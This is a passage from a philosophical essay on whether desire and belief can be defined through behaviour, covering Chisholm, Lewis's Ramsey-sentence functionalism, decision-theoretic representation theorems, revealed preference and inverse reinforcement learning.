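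### Three ways out

Chisholm examined three attempts, beginning with definitions of thought by means of language. A. J. Ayer had suggested that thinking of a unicorn involves being disposed to use symbols that designate unicorns. But "designates" is itself intentional, because the German word *Einhorn* designates unicorns whether or not there are any. Carnap had proposed a behavioural account, on which a word's meaning for a speaker is the condition an object must fulfil for him to be willing to apply the word to it. Suppose Karl, a German speaker, mistakes a fox for a dog and says yes when asked "*Hund?*" By this definition, the fox fulfils the meaning of *Hund*, his word for dog. We could require only that Karl usually says yes to objects of that kind. But if this is the only fox he ever meets, it then fails to fulfil the meaning of *Fuchs*, his word for fox. The natural fix is to speak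 of the condition Karl *believes* the object to fulfil, and Carnap later conceded that "designates" should be defined in terms of belief.

The next attempt used signs. On a common theory, a bell is a sign of food to a dog if it affects the dog as food would. The theory needs to specify how similar the effects must be. If one shared effect is enough, every stimulus is a sign of every other, since all of them cause some activity in the nerves. If the bell must have all the effects of food, it is a sign of food only if the dog tries to eat it. If the bell must have effects that only food can have, only food can be a sign of food.

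Suppes thought this argument much too crude, because it ignores learning and ignores that scientists always select which effects to study. He proposed four conditions. Before training, the probability that the dog salivates is close to 1 when it gets food and close to 0 when it hears only the bell. During training, the bell and the food come together, and the dog salivates. After training, the probability that it salivates at the bell alone is close to 1. These conditions distinguish a trained dog from an untrained one without referring to any mental state.

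However, they don't settle what the bell is a sign of. If the smell of meat also made the dog salivate before training, and came with the food each time, then the bell also meets the conditions for being a sign of the smell. Chisholm had also anticipated definitions that require earlier experience of the thing signified. He had never seen the President, so under such a definition no announcement could have signified to him that the President was about to arrive.

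Chisholm thought the best hope was to define expectation, and then to define belief in terms of it. Perhaps to expect something is to be in a bodily state that its occurrence would fulfil or its absence would disrupt, where fulfilment is a kind of reinforcement and disruption a kind of shock or surprise. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within 25 minutes. His state will not be fulfilled if he meets her but takes her for someone else, and it may be fulfilled if he meets a stranger and takes her for his aunt. So the definition must mention who he thinks he has met. Meeting his aunt at the railway station could also surprise him if he believes he is at the bus terminal, so the definition must mention where he believes he is. If he isn't much concerned about her and stays only briefly, he may feel neither fulfilment nor surprise. We could add that he is looking for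 her, but "looking for" is intentional, and even then satisfying some stronger desire might distract him.

The example is about expectation, but the repairs to the definition mention both perception and desire. Defining wanting juice as a state that getting juice would end would be just as hard, because if the woman drank juice but believed it was squash, she might keep looking for juice.

Chisholm did not claim to have proved that every definition must fail. He allowed that one might describe the simplest expectations of infants and animals without intentional terms, and that someone might yet build an account of belief from those expectations.

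### Spartans and pretenders

Putnam argued that behavioural definitions would fail even if their circularity were acceptable. He imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain as we do and dislike it, but have trained themselves never to wince or cry out and mention their pain only in calm, pleasant voices. To answer the objection that their children still scream, he supposed that after millions of years the children are born sharing their parents' convictions. In a further version, the adults no longer admit to feeling pain and pretend not to know the word, though they still think to themselves that they will scream if the pain lasts another minute.

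Putnam argued that evidence other than overt behaviour could distinguish such people from people who feel nothing. Scientists might, for example, discover brain waves that they could decode into a person's unspoken thoughts. If these people's brain waves decoded into coherent complaints about pain, pain would be the best explanation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ned Block later added the reverse case of perfect pretenders, who feel no pain but always act as if they do. If both cases are possible, behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for pain.

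We can imagine a similar case for desire, in which the members of some order long for wine but never drink it, never glance at it and always deny wanting it. A behaviourist can say that a paralysed person who wants wine would reach for it if she were able, and can describe what stops her in physical terms, as damage to her spinal cord. But what stops the members of the order is a stronger desire, so the behaviourist has to mention desire again to describe the obstacle, which makes the definition circular. The example may be less damaging to a behavioural definition of desire than Putnam's is to one of pain, because these people still have an urge to drink which they are holding back. Putnam's argument also applies only to definitions that stop at outward behaviour, since his imagined scientists settle the question by examining what happens inside people.

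### Circular wording and ambiguous behaviour

Behavioural definitions of desire face two problems, and solving one would not solve the other. The first is that the definition of "want" contains "want" or "believe", which makes it circular. A different form of definition might remove the circle, such as David Lewis's proposal to define the whole group of mental terms together. The second problem, which would remain, is that behaviour is ambiguous. When the woman opens the fridge, she may want juice and believe there is some inside, or she may want to cool her face and believe the fridge is cold. Johnson's bare head fits a wish to be rained on and a belief that rain is coming, but it equally fits a wish for sun and a belief that the sky will clear. Watching for longer would rule out some of these pairs. Whether it could ever leave only one depends on how far choices fix beliefs and desires,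 however we define those terms.

### Giving up the reduction

Chisholm accepted that we need a special vocabulary for the mind, at least until someone finds a way to do without it. This is reasonable, but it gives little help in deciding what has desires, because the marks apply to sentences, and anyone can say that a river wants to reach the sea. A more useful test is whether we could replace the sentence with a physical description without losing anything. We can do this for the cash register, but people disagree about whether a physical description of the rat at its lever would leave something out, and the marks do not settle that disagreement.

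In "Mental Events" (1970), Donald Davidson tried to explain why the reduction fails. He argued that we attribute beliefs and desires to people as parts of a pattern that must make reasonable sense. Suppose the woman says she wants juice, knows there is some in the kitchen and has nothing else to do, but stays in her chair. We would begin to doubt that she wants it, and might decide she was only being polite. A physicist can describe the chair without asking whether its states are reasonable. Davidson concluded that no strict laws can link mental descriptions to physical ones, although he also held that each particular mental event is a physical event.

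This explains well why the repairs never end, since any attribution can change in the light of others. It is weaker as an argument against every kind of definition. Generalisations with exceptions are good enough for medicine and geology, so the lack of strict laws might still leave room for an approximate physical account of desire. Davidson also argued elsewhere that a creature without language has no beliefs, and that desires require beliefs, which would mean that the rat does not want sugar. Few people who have kept a pet would accept that, and the role of reasonableness in interpreting human beings isn't a strong enough reason to accept it.

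W. V. Quine agreed with Chisholm that intentional vocabulary is irreducible. In *Word and Object* (1960), he took this as a reason to exclude that vocabulary from serious science but not from daily life. Paul Churchland went further in 1981, defending a position called eliminativism. He treated everyday talk of belief and desire as a theory that had explained little about sleep, learning or mental illness and had barely improved since ancient Greece. He expected neuroscience to replace it, as chemistry replaced alchemy.

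Irreducibility alone is a poor reason for elimination. Economists use the concept of money even though nobody can define it in the language of physics. Churchland's complaint about explanatory failure is more serious, but it overlooks how well the everyday theory predicts behaviour. If Jones promises to meet his aunt's train, she can predict where he will be at three o'clock without knowing anything about his brain. The concepts could also be revised instead of abolished. Moore (2021), in *Belief and Cognitive Science*, argues for bringing belief into cognitive science while accepting that new evidence may eventually split the concept into several.

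Suppes recommended avoiding intentional vocabulary without declaring it mistaken. Newton's mechanics does not define Aristotle's distinction between natural and violent motion, and physicists made progress without such a definition. Suppes thought a science of behaviour could do the same. He cited studies of betting in laboratories and at race tracks, which found that most people overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones. He said this finding does not depend on intentional notions, but it seems to. A man who bets on long shots may overrate their chances, or he may know the odds and enjoy the prospect of a big win. To infer an overestimate from his bets, the experimenter must assume something about what he wants.

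P. F. Strawson (1992) argues in *Analysis and Metaphysics* that circularity is not always a fault. He contrasts two kinds of analysis. One breaks a concept into simpler ones, and it fails if the original concept reappears among them. The other traces how a concept connects with related concepts, as a grammarian sets out the rules that fluent speakers already follow. If we have to mention perception to explain knowledge, and knowledge to explain perception, we may still learn a good deal from the explanation. Some circles are too small to teach us much. Strawson's example is the proposal that we believe whatever we would sincerely affirm, where speaking sincerely means believing what one says. He thinks that belief, desire and intentional action are distinct, but that we can understand each only in relation to the others.

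This is a good defence of the definition we ended with. A person who wants a drink will do what she believes will get her one, unless she wants something else more. That is true and informative, and it explains why she might go to a fridge that turns out to be empty. But it helps mainly people who can already recognise wanting, as a grammar of Spanish written in Spanish helps mainly people who can read Spanish. Someone unsure whether a rat or a thermostat wants anything needs a way to identify belief, desire or intentional action without relying on the other two. Observation doesn't provide one, because what we see is movement, and on Strawson's account we must already connect a movement with a belief and a desire to count it as an intentional action.

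Grice also concluded that it was a mistake to define belief and wanting separately. But he still hoped to connect them with behaviour by treating "belief" and "wanting" as terms in a theory and explaining them together through the laws in which they appear.

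## Does defining belief and desire together remove the circle?

Grice hoped to explain "belief" and "wanting" together, which requires a way to introduce several terms at once. The philosopher David Lewis had already set one out in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), and he applied it to the mind in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972).

### The detective's story

In Lewis's example, a detective explains the murder of Mr Body to the people gathered in a country house. He says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda. On Tuesday night Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and when the bomb went off X fired three shots through the French windows. The detective never explains the names "X", "Y" and "Z", but his listeners understand by the end that X is whoever did the things X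 does in the story, and likewise for Y and Z.

The description of X mentions Y and Z, and the descriptions of Y and Z mention X. This does no harm, because the listeners can look for three people who fit the whole story at once. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard fit it, in that order, and no other three people do, then X is Plum. Simultaneous equations work the same way. The equations *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* − *y* = 4 each have many solutions, but only *x* = 7 and *y* = 3 satisfy both.

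Lewis treats mental terms like the detective's names. The story is common-sense psychology, which he describes as the platitudes everyone knows about how mental states, stimuli and bodily responses cause one another. Let *T* be these platitudes joined into one sentence, and let **t** be the list of mental terms in it. Every other word in *T* is an old term, meaning one we already understand. We then replace the mental terms with a list of variables, **x**.

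| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | *T*[**t**] | Belief, desire and the rest have these causes and effects. |
| Ramsey sentence | ∃**x** *T*[**x**] | Some list of states has these causes and effects. |
| Modified Ramsey sentence | ∃₁**x** *T*[**x**] | Exactly one list of states has them. |
| Modified Carnap sentence | ∃₁**x** *T*[**x**] → *T*[**t**] | If exactly one list has them, it is the list of belief, desire and the rest. |
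| Explicit definition | **t** = ι**x** *T*[**x**] | Belief, desire and the rest are the one list of states that has these causes and effects. |

Frank Ramsey noticed that a theory's Ramsey sentence implies every sentence in old terms alone that the theory itself implies. Carnap proposed that the conditional ∃**x** *T*[**x**] → *T*[**t**] gives the new terms their meaning. Lewis replaced this with two rules: if exactly one list fits the theory, the new terms name the items on it, and if no list or more than one fits, they name nothing. Together, these rules are equivalent to the explicit definition in the last row. Its right-hand side contains only variables and old terms, so the definition isn't circular.

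### One belief and one desire

Suppose a psychological theory has only two mental terms, *b* for believing that there is juice in the fridge and *d* for wanting a drink, and only one law, that *b* and *d* together cause walking to the fridge. Its Ramsey sentence is "There are states *x* and *y* which together cause walking to the fridge."

Suppose also that two states of the thirsty woman's brain, *n*₁ and *n*₂, together cause her to walk to the fridge. The list *n*₁, *n*₂ fits the theory, but so does *n*₂, *n*₁, because the law gives both states the same role. Since two lists fit, "*b*" and "*d*" name nothing. It is as if the equations had been *x* + *y* = 10 and *xy* = 21, which 7 and 3 satisfy in either order.

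Lewis's rule would be too broad if we relaxed it to say that someone wants a drink if she is in any state that can take second place on a list that fits. Both *n*₁ and *n*₂ can take second place, so a woman who had just drunk a litre of water would count as wanting a drink merely because she believed there was juice in the fridge.

The two states differ in what causes them, so we can add laws about their causes:

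1. Seeing juice in the fridge causes *b*.
2. Going without water causes *d*.
3. *b* and *d* together cause walking to the fridge.

The swapped list now fits only if seeing the juice causes *n*₂ and going without water causes *n*₁. The first may be true, since the sight of juice can make people want a drink. But going without water doesn't make people believe that there is juice in the fridge, so the swapped list fails. If no other list fits, we can define the desire by itself:

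*d* = ι*y* ∃*x* ∀*u* ∀*v* (*T*[*u*, *v*] ↔ (*u* = *x* and *v* = *y*))

Wanting a drink is the state *y* that, together with some state *x*, forms the only pair that fits the three laws.

Another list probably does fit. Going without water makes the woman's blood more concentrated, and this helps to send her to the fridge, so the concentration of her blood satisfies the laws about *d* just as well as *n*₂ does. A fourth law, such as that drinking soon ends *d*, could exclude it, because thirst usually fades within minutes of a drink, before most of the water has reached the blood. Lewis describes the same requirement in biology. If biologists define a hormone by the cells that secrete it and what it regulates, they must also know that no other substance fits before they can say which chemical it is.

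Laws about what causes a mental state may need to mention other mental states. Bealer (1978), in *An Inconsistency in Functionalism*, points out that going without food may not make someone want food if he believes that eating will give him painful cramps. Including this belief in the law would put belief back into a behaviourist's definition of desire, but Lewis can give the belief its own variable.

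### What fits the theory, and how closely?

Lewis's definition leaves open what kind of state wanting a drink is. If neuroscientists found that only *n*₂ fits the definition, it would follow that wanting a drink is *n*₂. Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, stress that we would be deducing this rather than guessing it. The premise about what wanting a drink does comes from common sense, and the premise about which state does it comes from brain science.

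A different state may play the same role in another species, or even in another person. Lewis allows for this by applying the definition to one species or one person at a time, much as "the mayor" names different people in different towns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such definitions do not require the states to be physical.

The requirement that only one list fits seems too strict for desire. Suppose surgeons found that each half of the woman's brain contained its own state with all the causes and effects of wanting a drink. Nobody would conclude that she wanted nothing, even though Lewis thinks we would be inclined to call the detective's story false if two different trios fitted it. The relaxed rule, on which any state that can fill the second place in a list counts as the desire, gives the right answer, and it is safe once the laws exclude the swap. According to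 Bealer, Grice's definitions had this form.

Some of the platitudes may also be false. If the detective says Y was in the attic at 11:17 and the true time was 11:37, no one fits his story exactly, but we would still say that he had identified the murderers. Lewis therefore lets the terms name whatever fits best, provided that it fits well enough and nothing else fits equally well. He also suggests requiring only most of the platitudes, such as any two out of three. If nothing fits well enough, as happened with phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, then none of the mental terms names anything and nobody believes or wants anything, which is roughly what Churchland expected.

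Lewis says that nearness is hard to analyse but easy to understand. It is easy to understand for a mistake about the time, but less so for a rat. A rat can't say what it wants, so it fails every platitude about telling others. Whether it still fits most of the platitudes depends on how many of them are about conversation. A thermostat raises the opposite problem, because it fits the pattern in our three laws. The temperature of the room causes one of its states, the owner's turning the dial causes another, and the two together switch on the heater. A psychology that required only this pattern would give the thermostat a belief and a desire, so the longer list of platitudes must exclude it.

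Lewis didn't supply that list, and Stich (1983), in *The Theory-Theory*, doubts that anyone could without being arbitrary. If Maggie believes that all Italians love pasta and learns that Sven is Italian, we expect her to conclude that Sven loves pasta. We don't expect this if she instead learns something logically equivalent to "Sven is Italian" that a clever logician would need a week to prove equivalent. Many inferences fall between these cases. Some people would expect Maggie to make them and others wouldn't, and nothing settles which of them help to define belief. The choice of list matters less for people, who fit nearly any reasonable one, than for rats and thermostats.

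### Can a behaviourist use the same definition?

Schlosser argues that a behaviourist can use Lewis's definition even though it refers to states inside a person. Philosophers now commonly accept that a disposition has a causal basis. A glass, for example, is fragile because of its molecular structure. If a person's dispositions to behave also have causal bases, the variables in a Ramsey sentence can stand for those bases. The bases can also interfere with one another. Someone disposed to fall asleep when tired may lie awake because he has drunk a lot of coffee and is disposed to become nervous when he does. Similarly, the basis of one of the woman's dispositions could keep her on the phone and away from the fridge, and neither the basis nor the disposition need count as a desire under the definition.

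Schlosser thinks representation is what still separates behaviourism from functionalism, the view that causal roles define mental states. A functionalist can suppose that a state inside the woman represents juice, whereas a behaviourist must find the content of her desire in the behaviour she is disposed to produce. This is difficult when she wants an outcome but doesn't yet know how to bring it about. Someone may want to move to another town before making any plan, and no particular kind of behaviour corresponds to that desire. They might be disposed to look at adverts for flats, but so might someone who is only curious about flats.

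However, Schlosser's behaviourist, who avoids the circle by using Ramsey sentences, can no longer hold that outward behaviour settles what someone wants. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block explains that for a functionalist, a system could have all the inputs and outputs that go with a desire and still lack the desire, if its internal states did not affect one another in the right way. A behaviourist who uses Ramsey sentences has to agree, since these sentences require several internal states that interact.

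### Two objections from logic

A Ramsey sentence can be too easy to satisfy. The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in 1928 against Russell, who held that our knowledge of the physical world is largely knowledge of its structure. Newman showed that any collection with enough members can be arranged to have any given structure.

To apply this to desire, suppose we replace "causes" in the three laws as well as "*b*" and "*d*". The laws then become the sentence that there are states *x* and *y*, and some relation *R*, such that seeing juice has *R* to *x*, going without water has *R* to *y*, and *x* and *y* together have *R* to walking to the fridge. Let *x* be the woman's height and *y* her shoe size. Since *R* can be any relation, we can choose the one that holds in exactly these three cases. The sentence is then true regardless of what she believes or wants.

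Lewis can answer this because he never replaces "causes". In 1967 the philosopher John Winnie published a related proof, which allowed words such as "bigger than" to change their meaning when applied to the unobserved things in a theory. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis replied that old words keep their meaning when applied to those things. If "causes" keeps its meaning, the woman's shoe size does not fit, because going without water has no effect on it. This is a good reply, but it makes the definition depend on a notion of causation that is more than a pattern.

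Bealer objects that functionalists contradict themselves. As he describes them, they hold that mental terms have functional definitions but no ordinary definitions in terms of behaviour. He relies on a theorem that the logician Evert Beth published in 1953 about first-order logic, which can generalise about things but not about their properties. The theorem applies when, in every case a theory allows, the facts stated in old terms determine what a new term applies to. Beth proved that the new term is then equivalent, given the theory, to some formula in old terms alone. So if facts about behaviour determine who wants what in this way, "wants" has an ordinary behavioural definition. Bealer concludes that functional definitions work only where ordinary ones exist, and so are unnecessary.

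But Lewis requires only that exactly one list of states in fact fits the theory, and he accepts that several could have. Our three laws don't rule out a creature with a duplicate of *d*, so Beth's theorem doesn't apply to them. Bealer has a second argument, about definitions that only have to be correct in fact. It assumes that we could put everything psychology deals with into a single order without using mental terms, partly by giving each person a place in a universal family tree. Even if we could, the argument would show only that an ordinary definition exists, and perhaps nobody could ever find it. Bealer suggests, without committing himself, that finding it may be the only way to check a functional definition, but a neuroscientist could presumably check one by looking for the states.

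Griffin (2024), in *Is Functionalism Inconsistent?*, argues that the appeal to Beth's theorem also fails in certain logics beyond first-order logic. He adds that the argument at best challenges no position that functionalists hold, and at worst equivocates between two senses of "definable". The argument does seem not to challenge Lewis's position, since he was offering explicit definitions, not denying that they were possible.

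Bealer also objects that Lewis's account of new terms can't apply to "want", which is an old word. Lewis had already granted that nobody introduced mental terms as part of a theory. He called the idea that someone did a myth, but a good one if our words mean what they would have meant had it been true. As evidence, he noted that the platitudes seem true by definition and that many philosophers have found behaviourism plausible. This is fairly weak evidence, since platitudes might seem true by definition merely because everyone has known them since childhood.

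### Hidden mental terms

Lewis's old terms can be any words we understand, whether or not we can analyse them. According to a University of Manchester summary of one of his letters, he also rejected the idea that some concepts are more basic than others. He therefore had no general reason to exclude mental words from the old terms. But a definition meant to help someone who doubts whether a rat wants anything should exclude them, and they are easy to miss. For example, Bealer quotes the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who explained mental states by their place in a system whose output can represent "intentional action". This assumes that we can already tell intentional actions from other movements.

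Even our three laws contain doubtful words. "Seeing juice" suggests that the woman recognises it as juice. We could instead write "light from the juice reaches her open eyes", but she might not notice the juice and so not form the belief. "Walking to the fridge" could include sleepwalking. Describing only the movements of her legs would raise Hamlyn's difficulty about posting a letter.

Lewis could also treat "notices" and "tries" as new terms and define them along with belief and desire without bringing the circle back. But each old term we turn into a variable leaves fewer terms with a fixed meaning, which makes it more likely that several lists of states will fit the theory.

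Grice attached the phrase "other things being equal" to psychological laws. Bealer finds another hidden mental term in this phrase, since it can conceal the earlier condition that the person has no stronger conflicting want. Lewis's platitudes avoid the phrase by stating what people tend to do with a certain probability.

### The unlimited number of desires

People can want endlessly many things, from juice to a change of government. Stich argues that most beliefs have no typical causes or effects that could be used to define them. Believing that Ouagadougou is the capital of Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) does not lead people to do anything in particular. The belief that Buckingham Palace is full of pickles has no typical causes, because nobody has ever held it.

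Lewis has a good answer to the worry that the definition would be infinitely long. He says there is only one state of belief, which relates people to propositions just as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers. Nobody defines 20 degrees and 21 degrees separately. If we treat desire the same way, one law can cover every case: for any outcome *p* and action *A*, someone who wants *p* and believes that doing *A* would bring *p* about tends to do *A*.

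Desires about desires need separate treatment. A smoker may want not to want cigarettes, so the word "want" appears again in the description of what she wants. If we replace both occurrences of "want" with a variable for an inner state, her desire seems to be about an inner state she may never have heard of, rather than about wanting. Bealer (1997), in *Self-Consciousness*, thinks functionalists cannot solve a problem of this kind. McCullagh, in *Functionalism and Self-Consciousness*, proposes a way around it by requiring that the roles by which someone identifies her own mental states be ones that states could also play in simpler creatures. We might then define wanting for creatures that never think about their own desires, and use that definition to explain what the smoker wants to be rid of.

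The comparison with temperature also leaves out how a state comes to have one content rather than another. The centigrade scale has fixed points, since water freezes at 0 and boils at 100, but the general law about wanting has none. It holds if *n*₁ and *n*₂ are about juice and having a drink, and equally if they are about a cold fridge and cooling her face. This is like the earlier swap, except that the contents change and the states stay put. Laws about causes help again, because going without water makes people want to drink, not to cool their faces. They help much less with wanting to move to another town, which has no standard cause. For desires like that, our evidence is mostly what the person chooses.

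## Do a system's choices fix what it believes and desires?

Any one of the thirsty woman's choices fits several pairs of belief and desire. In 1926 Frank Ramsey worked out how an observer might separate the two by offering her bets. His essay "Truth and Probability" assumes that she picks the option with the highest expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number for how much she wants it. A bet's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by her degree of belief that it will happen.

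### Ramsey's procedure

The observer starts by looking for a proposition that she believes to degree one half. Suppose she would rather have juice than nothing. The observer tosses a coin and offers her two bets: juice if it lands heads and nothing if tails, or nothing if heads and juice if tails. Let *P* be her degree of belief in heads, and let *J* and *N* be the utilities of juice and nothing. If she is indifferent between the bets, then

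*PJ* + (1 − *P*)*N* = *PN* + (1 − *P*)*J*

This rearranges to (2*P* − 1)(*J* − *N*) = 0. Since *J* and *N* differ, *P* must be one half.

The observer can now use the coin to measure utilities. Suppose juice is worth 100 and nothing is worth 0. If she is indifferent between a glass of water and a coin toss for juice or nothing, water is worth 50. If she is indifferent between tea and a coin toss for juice or water, tea is worth 75. The numbers 0 and 100 are arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* gives calendar years as another example of such a scale, since the Christian and Buddhist systems number the same years differently.

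We can then use these utilities to work out her other degrees of belief. Suppose she is indifferent between tea and a bet that gives her juice if it rained in Paris yesterday and nothing if it didn't. If *Q* is her degree of belief that it rained, 100*Q* = 75, so *Q* is 0.75.

The coin's outcome has to be something she doesn't care about for its own sake, which Ramsey called ethically neutral. "Tomorrow will be hot" might not qualify, because she may enjoy juice more on a hot day. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a theorem that doesn't need ethically neutral propositions. The procedure also assumes that her degrees of belief in a proposition and in its denial add up to one, so it can't show that they do.

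A more basic limit is that she has to understand the bets and believe that the observer will pay. Ramsey imagined an experimenter who could persuade the subject that the experimenter had the power of the Almighty. The procedure can't be used on a rat, because a rat can't understand a bet. It measures how strong her beliefs and desires are once we know that she has some and roughly what they are about.

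### Three theorems

Later writers proved representation theorems, which show that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, we can describe the agent as always preferring the option with the higher expected utility. The best-known theorems differ in what the agent ranks and in how much the numbers used to calculate expected utility can vary while still fitting the agent's preferences.

| Theorem | What the agent ranks | Main assumptions | How unique the numbers are |
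|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944) | Lotteries with stated probabilities | Preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and ignore whatever two lotteries have in common | Utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The theorem does not measure beliefs. |
| Savage (1954) | Acts, each with an outcome in every possible state of the world | Preferences ignore states in which two acts have the same outcome, and an outcome is worth the same in every state | There is one set of probabilities. Utilities are unique apart from zero and unit. |
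| Bolker and Jeffrey (1960s) | Propositions, including ones about the agent's own acts | "A or B" ranks between A and B when they exclude each other, and tests of equal probability agree | Probabilities and utilities can usually change together. |

Preferences are complete if the agent can compare any two options. They are transitive if an agent that prefers juice to tea and tea to water also prefers juice to water. They are continuous if, for that agent, some lottery between juice and water is exactly as good as tea.

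In the Bolker and Jeffrey theorem, the same preferences can fit more than one set of probabilities and utilities. Suppose a woman thinks sun and rain equally likely, and gives them utilities of 1 and −1. We can multiply each probability by one plus half the utility, and divide each utility by the same factor. She now counts as 75 per cent confident of sun, with utilities of ⅔ for sun and −2 for rain. The average is still zero, and she ranks every proposition as before, however finely we divide up the possibilities. This rescaling fails if some possibility has a utility below −2, because its probability would become negative. This is why the theorem gives unique probabilities only if utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

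### Different beliefs, same choices

Savage's theorem seems to do better, but only because it assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Suppose we offer someone a voucher for juice tomorrow that is valid only if the day is hot, or one that is valid only if the day is cold. She takes the hot-day voucher. Here are two descriptions of her:

| | First description | Second description |
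|---|---|---|
| Probability of a hot day | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Utility of juice on a hot day | 4 | 6 |
| **Product** | **3** | **3** |
| Probability of a cold day | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Utility of juice on a cold day | 4 | 2 |
| **Product** | **1** | **1** |

In the first description, she expects a hot day. In the second, she has no idea about the weather but likes juice more in the heat. Her choice depends only on probability times utility, and these products are the same in both descriptions. If we adjust the utilities of tea, water and everything else in the same proportions, the two descriptions imply the same choice in every situation she could face.

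Savage's theorem always gives the first description, in which utilities don't depend on the state. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that the standard theorems misdescribe anyone whose utilities do depend on the state, which arguably includes most of us. Counting "juice on a hot day" and "juice on a cold day" as different outcomes, to restore the assumption, would require the agent to rank impossible acts. Savage's acts can attach any outcome to any state, including juice-on-a-hot-day to a cold day.

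In practice we could often settle the matter by finding out whether she had seen the forecast. That is good evidence, but it concerns what caused her belief, not what she chooses. She wants juice on both descriptions, and she wants it more than tea if tea is worth less than juice on either one. Her choices don't determine how much she wants juice in each kind of weather, or what weather she expects.

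### Do the numbers describe a mind?

Her choices don't even settle whether her beliefs are probabilities. The philosopher Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that we could replace each probability *p* with *b* = 9*p* + 1, so that an impossibility gets 1 and a certainty gets 10. These numbers break the laws of probability, because her beliefs in a hot day and in a cold day now add up to 11. But suppose she multiplies each utility by *b*, adds up the results and subtracts the sum of the utilities. This always gives nine times the expected utility, so she would choose exactly as before. For the hot-day voucher on the first description, the expected utility is 3 and the new calculation gives (7.75 × 4) + (3.25 × 0) − 4 = 27.

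This seems less worrying than the voucher example, since *b* looks like another scale for the same confidence, as Fahrenheit is another scale for temperature. But it shows that someone who thinks our beliefs really are probabilities needs a reason beyond our choices.

Meacham and Weisberg object more generally that being able to represent someone as maximising expected utility does not show that she has the beliefs and desires we assigned. In their example, we could represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it would not follow that it is one. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that representation theorems do not guarantee that the constructed probabilities match a person's degrees of belief.

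In Meacham and Weisberg's main example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences among actions unchanged. He now places a high value on putting Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still prefers actions that keep her safe. The theorem assigns him the beliefs and desires he had before the blow. A functionalist might doubt that such a case is possible, because it is hard to see what would make a state a desire to endanger Irene if it never inclined Holmes to do so. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection adds an assumption connecting desire with preference, and they say the theorem needs such an assumption.

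They then ask whether such an assumption is empirical. If it is, it looks false. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off the desk, and most of us sometimes give in to a temptation that we know is against our interests. If the assumption is not empirical, and "utility" means whatever number the theorem assigns, then the numbers may have little to do with the beliefs and desires we were asking about, in which case we would have defined a new word, not desire. This objection seems right against using the theorems as definitions, but it doesn't apply to using them to measure desires that we have other reasons to believe in.

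### Preference and choice

The theorems concern preferences, so a definition of desire must still say when preferring something amounts to wanting it. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, propose that someone desires *p* if she prefers *p* to not-*p*, holding everything else constant. Suppose she likes gin and tonic best, then an empty glass, then neat gin, then plain tonic. She counts as desiring gin and tonic together, but not as desiring gin, because without tonic she would rather not have it. That seems correct, but the definition also oddly implies that everyone desires, in a weak sense, that it either rain or not rain.

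But "prefer" is too close in meaning to "want" to keep the definition from being circular. The economist Paul Samuelson had hoped to avoid this problem by describing choices instead of preferences. According to the theory of revealed preference that grew out of his work, someone who takes *x* when she could have had *y* reveals that she prefers *x* to *y*.

Amartya Sen argued that choices alone do not show what someone believes and desires. In one of his examples, a guest declines the last apple but would have taken one if there had been two. If we describe his options only as "an apple" and "nothing", his choices are inconsistent. They make sense once we know that he thinks it rude to take the last apple, which makes taking it a different option from taking one of two, but we could not learn this from his movements alone.

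The philosopher Daniel Hausman stressed that a choice reveals a preference only among the options as the chooser understands them. Romeo chooses to die when he could have lived with Juliet, but he does not prefer death to life with her, because he believes she is dead. We therefore need to know what someone believes before we can tell what her choice reveals.

*Theory of Purposive Behavior, Desire, and Belief* (1980), a philosophy dissertation, accepts this and tries to define "believing something to be an alternative" in terms of behaviour before defining preference. But it explains the relevant beliefs as readiness to pursue certain means when pursuing certain ends. This works only if we can identify the ends independently of those beliefs, which is hard to do, as the example of the cat at the mousehole showed.

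### Perfect planners and perfect failures

Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they tried to work out goals from behaviour automatically. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied this problem in 2000 under the name inverse reinforcement learning. The program observes a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. It then looks for a reward function that would make this policy the best one available. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Ng and Russell found that many reward functions always fit the observed policy. If every action has a reward of zero, for example, every policy is optimal. To choose among the remaining reward functions, they looked for those under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

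This assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function *R* together with a planner *p*, which turns rewards into a policy. Suppose someone at the fridge always takes juice. At least four descriptions fit:

- Juice is worth 1, water 0.5 and nothing 0, and she picks the highest number.
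- Juice is worth −1, water −0.5 and nothing 0, and she picks the lowest number.
- Everything is worth 0, and she takes juice regardless of what it is worth.
- Whatever she does is worth 1 and everything else 0, and she picks the highest number.

The second description makes her a perfect anti-planner, who hates juice and reliably does what is worst by her own standards. We can construct such a description for any agent by reversing both the rewards and the planner, and watching the agent in more situations will never rule it out. For any policy and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that policy from that reward function.

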